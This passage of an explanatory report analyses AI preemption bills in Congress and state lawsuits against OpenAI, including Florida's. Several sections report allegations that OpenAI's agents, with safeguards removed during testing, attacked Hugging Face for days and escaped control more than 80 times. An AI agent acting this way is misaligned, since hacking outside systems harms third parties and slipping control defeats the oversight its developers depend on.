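House leaders sent the bill to the energy and commerce committee and the science committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of 9 September.

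### The Senate proposals

Two Senate proposals would each give AI developers a federal duty of care. In March Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Developers would have to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the FTC would write the detailed rules, according to the National Law Review. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* adds that the Energy Department would study the most advanced systems, including how people might lose control of them.

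That duty covers ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, so it overlaps with Florida's negligence and design claims. The savings clause would determine whether it replaced them. Congress can add a federal duty without removing the state one, as it did with car safety standards, which generally do not prevent an injured driver from suing the manufacturer.

By September, a more powerful group of senators was negotiating a different bill: Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would require developers to design their most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge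 that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. But in September he said he might hold one.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. By 14 September, the negotiators had not published any text.

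Nobody can say how far the override would reach without seeing its wording. The talks were about catastrophes, and Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats, which have little to do with misleading advertisements, so a court would be unlikely to apply the override to Florida's deception claims unless the senators wrote it very broadly. The design claims would be less secure than the deception claims if the federal duty of care became the only one developers owed.

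Florida's request to halt new models would be the part of its lawsuit most at risk. If a federal agency could block a model and a company could appeal to a federal judge, Congress would have little reason to let a county court make the same decision separately. The senators could still allow it, but their plan to override state law suggests they did not intend to.

### The House plans of November

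Two plans released in the House on 19 November would instead keep stronger state laws in force. One comes from Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. It began as an outline rather than a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

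The other is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. She published a summary and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

Under this approach, federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, as it does with wages. Federal law requires employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour, but Florida requires more. Similarly, if a federal rule required developers to publish a safety framework, Florida could still require an audit too.

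Such a minimum would not stop Florida's deception or design claims, and it would give the state's request to halt new models its best chance of surviving in Congress. Florida could argue that an order halting new models is a stronger protection than federal law provides. OpenAI might answer that keeping stronger state safety laws is different from letting each state stop development altogether. The final text could settle the dispute by defining which state measures count as stronger.

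Neither plan would strengthen the injunction request under Florida law or remove the dormant Commerce Clause objection. Courts expect Congress to be unmistakably clear when it lets states burden interstate commerce, and a general statement that states may go further might not be enough.

### The effect on Florida's case

The table gives the likely result for each plan if Congress passed it while the case was pending, assuming the statute would apply to pending requests for an injunction.

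| Proposal | Deception claims | Design-defect claims | Order against new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Survive | Probably survive | Probably blocked |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Survive | Probably survive | Could go either way |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survive | Survive | Third-party approval probably blocked |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Probably survive | Unclear without a text | Probably blocked |
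| House plans, November 2026 | Survive | Survive | Probably survives |

The deception claims would largely survive under every plan because members of both parties accept that states can punish companies for lying to customers. Obernolte said so in 2025 even while defending a ten-year ban, and the White House took the same position in its March 2026 recommendations.

A broader bill could block those claims by overriding state laws "relating to" AI, omitting the savings clause for generally applicable laws, and requiring courts to dismiss pending cases, as Congress did for the gun industry. Such a bill would also protect companies from lawsuits by customers they had cheated, so even members who want uniform rules for AI would find it hard to vote for.

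### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI has long wanted federal rules to replace at least some state ones. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government get relief from state AI regulation. Two months later Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with fifty different sets of rules.

OpenAI's position had changed by 2026. On 2 June, the day after Uthmeier sued, the company published a blueprint for federal regulation of the most advanced models. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's first proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

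Reverse federalism is easier to defend than the relief OpenAI sought in 2025, because it would keep the substance of the state rules. It also fits the FRONTIER Act, which borrows heavily from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI would benefit from having one regulator and one set of documents. If Congress also preempted the state laws, states could not tighten the rules later.

Copying those laws into a federal statute would do little to stop Florida's suit, because they concern catastrophic risks and Florida has no such law. To block the deception claims, OpenAI would need Congress to override general consumer protection law, which is a much bigger request than uniform safety rules. A federal licensing or testing system would be more useful against the injunction, because the company could tell the judge in Highlands County that Congress had already chosen who should approve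 its models.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were among the largest early donors to Leading the Future, the committee that endorsed Perez and supported Donalds. The committee campaigns for a national AI framework.

### After the November elections

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this change to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees an opening for a federal standard and tougher oversight.

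The change weakens the supporters of broad preemption. Thune will no longer lead the majority, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. In the House, Trahan will be in the majority on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most AI legislation, and Obernolte will be in the minority. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act two weeks after the election, possibly because of this change. Many Democrats had objected to the preemption in her June draft, and she now needs Republican support less.

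Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has asked Congress for a national standard that overrides burdensome state laws, so he might veto a bill that left every state law in place. A compromise closer to the original FRONTIER Act, with preemption limited to catastrophic risks, seems more likely to become law than a bill that overrides all state AI laws or one that overrides none.

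The present Congress ends on 3 January, and bills that have not passed by then expire. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a standalone bill, so if it doesn't pass, they or their successors would have to reintroduce it. The annual defence bill is a quicker route because Congress nearly always passes it, which is why House leaders tried to use it for preemption in 2025.

Delay in Congress helps Florida because, until a federal statute takes effect, the judge in Highlands County can decide the injunction request under existing law and the state can keep gathering evidence for its claims.

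## How one state's suit affects companies and other states

While Congress was debating preemption, at least ten more states sued OpenAI in their own courts, mostly under general law. A single state cannot easily set nationwide rules for ChatGPT, but several cases together could push OpenAI to change the product for all users.

### The suits that followed Florida's

Other attorneys general began to act within two weeks of Florida's complaint. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June as part of a joint investigation by 42 states. The subpoena demanded records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. In August Iowa led 15 states in an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

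The lawsuits came in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | State | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | False safety claims, unfair design, misuse of children's data, agents that hacked other companies |
| 23 October | Texas | Harmful advice and a chatbot that is addictive to children; the suit also names Altman |
| 16 November | California | Unfair competition and public nuisance through loss of control of AI agents |

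No judgment or settlement in these suits was on record by early December.

The eight October complaints resemble one another more than they resemble Florida's. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states used the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical. There is less evidence that anyone copied Florida. One sentence in Arizona's complaint closely matches paragraph 54 of Florida's, in which the Florida Attorney General's Office says OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. The wider theory is also the same, but it had already worked against Meta, so the states could have taken it from there.

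The eight states may have borrowed more from Florida's September motion. They asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Uthmeier had asked for a restriction on new models 16 days earlier.

Each state also used its own statutes. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* explains that Arizona treats ChatGPT's unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice as an unfair practice. Arkansas added claims under a state law on children's and teenagers' privacy. Montana's privacy law requires consent before a company uses design features to prolong a minor's time online. Iowa emphasised harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties.

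California's case differs most from Florida's because it concerns the testing of AI agents rather than children's use of ChatGPT. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. He says the company deliberately removed safeguards during testing and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

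Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A California judge could therefore restrict OpenAI's testing without raising the main constitutional objection to Florida's request, which is that it would regulate work in another state.

Attorneys general from both parties have brought suits. Republicans brought seven of the eight October cases and the Texas case, while Arizona's Kris Mayes and California's Bonta are Democrats.

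Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI but not the first to sue a chatbot maker. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued the company in May. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives an unofficial count of about 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States by mid-October. The blog's list of state cases wrongly includes Pennsylvania's.

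### How a state case can change a product everywhere

OpenAI could respond to a Florida ruling by changing ChatGPT only in Florida. Google did something similar in 2018 with a feature that matched selfies to paintings, withholding it from users in Illinois and Texas, which restrict the collection of face data. But separate versions cost money, because OpenAI would have to determine where each user was and test and update every version. If several states won different safeguards for teenagers, one strict version for the whole country might be cheaper. Retraining the underlying model would also change it for everyone who used it.

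In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Florida's suit may have contributed to the decision, but so may the many lawsuits by families. The dispute continues. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of the product's protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

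Before a trial, each side can demand the other's internal records through discovery. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the states currently rely on much the same chat logs and whistleblower accounts. If Florida obtained emails showing that Altman overruled safety staff, other states could demand them too. OpenAI could ask the judge to keep the emails confidential, but Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard.

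OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta included the figure in his complaint, where other states can read it. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

A company preparing to sell shares to the public has to warn buyers about serious legal risks, which gives it a reason to settle. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a public offering, at a valuation of $852 billion, days before news of the 42-state investigation.

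In a settlement, a company can agree to terms that a state judge could not easily impose. Clearview AI sold access to a database of faces taken from the internet. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell that access to most private businesses anywhere in the country.

In a larger example, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, settling claims by nearly every state. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, Fortune reported. A company that has accepted costly rules has a reason to want its rivals to follow them, and OpenAI already says that state policies should cover the whole industry.

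Attorneys general can share evidence and lawyers while keeping their cases separate. The October states filed separately so that local juries could hear the cases, according to Zweifel-Keegan. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in many courts at once, and a large loss in one would strengthen the other states' position in settlement talks. Those states can follow the example of New Mexico, which won $942 million in awards against Meta.

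### The tobacco precedent

Tobacco is the best-known example of states changing an industry through lawsuits. In May 1994 Mississippi sued cigarette makers to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers. Florida sued the next year and settled in 1997 for $11.3 billion.

The tobacco companies then wanted a $368.5 billion national deal that would have limited future lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress, but the bill died in the Senate in June 1998. Five months later, 46 states reached their own agreement with the four largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using cartoon characters in advertisements and take down their billboards. By then Minnesota, which had settled separately, had forced the industry to release millions of pages of internal documents.

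The agreement also avoided a preemption problem. Massachusetts tried to restrict outdoor cigarette advertising by regulation, but in *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on cigarette advertising preempted the restriction. The settlement's billboard ban remained in force because the companies had agreed to it. OpenAI could likewise agree to safeguards that a state had no power to order.

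The comparison with tobacco litigation fails. In 1994 Florida's legislature passed a law that let the state use statistics to prove that smoking had caused illness and stopped tobacco companies from blaming smokers for their own choices. Uthmeier has no such law, and Florida's House would not vote on DeSantis's AI bill. Decades of research had also linked smoking to disease, and states could add up their medical bills. Nobody has measured a comparable public cost from ChatGPT.

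Cigarettes also changed little from year to year, so a settlement could regulate them for decades, while detailed rules for a 2026 chatbot might be out of date within months. The First Amendment may also protect some of what a chatbot tells its users, which was not a concern in regulating cigarettes themselves.

### General law compared with AI-specific laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI-specific laws for the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to publish safety frameworks, mainly for catastrophic risks. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

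These laws apply before anyone is hurt, while Florida usually has to find a misleading advertisement or an injury first. But such laws don't always prevent harm. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

AI-specific laws are also clearer than FDUTPA. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and California gives them 15 days, so a company can tell whether it is late. FDUTPA bans "unfair" practices, but OpenAI may not learn whether its age checks are unfair until a judge rules on them.

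Clear definitions can leave gaps, however. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so a hack that injured nobody may not qualify under that part of the law. Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which have no such limit. A state with an AI-specific law may therefore still need its general laws.

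Under general law, an attorney general chooses which company to sue, and a judge or jury decides whether its conduct was acceptable. This gives individual officials and local courts more power than they have under the AI-specific laws, where elected legislators decide what companies must do and state officials enforce their decisions.

AI-specific laws are much more exposed to preemption than general laws. The December 2025 order is directed at them, and the FRONTIER Act would override large parts of all three. Florida's deception claims rest on general law and would survive most of the proposals in Congress. A state that wants its authority to last therefore has good reason to rely on general law, but that approach will give it less advance information about dangerous models.

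Uthmeier also wants an AI-specific law. In September, he proposed penalties for chatbots' role in crimes, including heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

### The arguments for one national rule

Altman told the Senate in 2025 that fifty different sets of rules would be hard to follow. The new lawsuits partly support his point, because Arkansas, Montana and Arizona rely on different statutes. But different rules don't necessarily conflict, and OpenAI could satisfy every state on parental consent by meeting the strictest state's standard. If two courts ordered incompatible safeguards for the same model, however, it could not comply with both.

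The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that differing state laws hurt start-ups because they cannot afford a large legal department. Supporters of the new state laws can answer that the main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. General law has no such threshold, so a small company with a companion chatbot could face a suit like Florida's. But online shops also have to obey every state's consumer law, and few people think Congress should exempt them.

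In November 2025, Trump wrote that China would easily catch up with the United States unless a single federal standard replaced state regulation. This argument is weak against most of Florida's claims, because honest advertising and age checks would do little to slow American research. It is much stronger against an order that stops OpenAI from developing new models while Chinese companies continue.

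David Sacks has pointed out that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and run it in a third. He argues that such a product is interstate commerce and that the federal government should regulate it. Cars and medicines are also interstate commerce, yet states apply their own injury laws to both unless federal law prevents it. This comparison gives less support to Florida's request to halt new models, because a halt would control development in California.

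### The arguments for state action

Supporters of state action first point out that there is no federal AI statute. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general told Congress that states need to use existing laws and develop new ones, especially to protect children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

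Federal regulators already have some power over AI companies. On 14 October, the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security and marketing. But the FTC can decide not to sue, and a state that had lost its own authority could not force it to sue.

Altman told Politico that society should tolerate "some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI offers. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered that attorneys general "refuse to accept that", according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). She said it was her job to take a company to court when it hurt children in her state.

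If Uthmeier won the broadest order he wants, people in Ohio, who had no vote on him, would lose access to new models along with Floridians. Florida's voters can remove an attorney general who handles such a case badly, and in November they narrowly kept Uthmeier.

Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, argues that Congress is too slow. State officials responded quickly to the July attack on Hugging Face, opening an inquiry in August and filing lawsuits by October. But winning a lawsuit takes much longer than filing one. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and did not win its first award until 2026. A federal agency with power over new models could act faster than the courts, but Congress would have to create it first.

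### Florida's private lawyers

Uthmeier hired Keller Postman, a Chicago law firm, to represent Florida against OpenAI. The journalist Jason Garcia (2026) reported in *Attorney General James Uthmeier is raising hundreds of thousands* that the firm works on a contingency fee, so it is paid only if the state recovers money. The contract could earn it up to $50 million.

Florida law limits such fees on a sliding scale. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) lets a firm take at most 25 per cent of the first $10 million recovered and 20 per cent of the next $5 million. The share falls to 5 per cent of any amount above $25 million. A recovery of $100 million would earn Keller Postman at most $8.5 million, and the fee could reach $50 million only if Florida recovered about $930 million.

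Keller Postman gave $50,000 to Uthmeier's fundraising committee in late February 2026, two months before he hired the firm. Jason Garcia found from records that the donation was its first campaign contribution in Florida. Ashley Keller, a founding partner who personally gave another $3,000, said the donation and the contract were unrelated, and that the firm was expanding in Florida and supported Uthmeier's policies. The timing creates an obvious appearance of a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that the donation won the contract.

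Critics also worry about the cost to the public. After Florida's tobacco settlement, arbitrators awarded the state's private lawyers $3.4 billion. The state later capped total fees at $50 million per case. ATRA, a business-backed group that wants to limit lawsuits, argued in *Private Attorneys Hired by State Should Not Reap a Windfall* (2023) that payments in Florida's opioid litigation far exceeded the cap.

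Florida has a similar contract with another firm for its case against Snap. Jason Garcia reported in *An unelected attorney general is handing lucrative contracts to favored law firms* that taxpayers would owe that firm its full fee if the companies responsible did not have to pay it.

The main argument for hiring private lawyers is that states could not otherwise afford some cases against large companies. These lawyers also bring specialist knowledge, as Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* notes. One firm that handles child-safety cases for states typically charges 20 per cent, a much higher share than Florida would pay on a large recovery.

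The contingency fee might still lead Keller Postman to prefer a large payment to a safer product, because the firm earns nothing from an order for better age checks unless Florida also recovers money. Uthmeier can reduce that risk by keeping control of the case. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), California's Supreme Court allowed local governments to use contingency-fee lawyers in a nuisance case over lead paint, as long as government lawyers made the important decisions.

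Private firms can also spread a legal strategy from state to state. The eight October states shared lawyers, and the firm handling Florida's case against Snap has a similar contract with Iowa. Sharing firms saves each state money, but it gives unelected firms considerable influence over which companies states sue and what they demand. California's complaint against OpenAI, by contrast, lists only lawyers from Bonta's own office.
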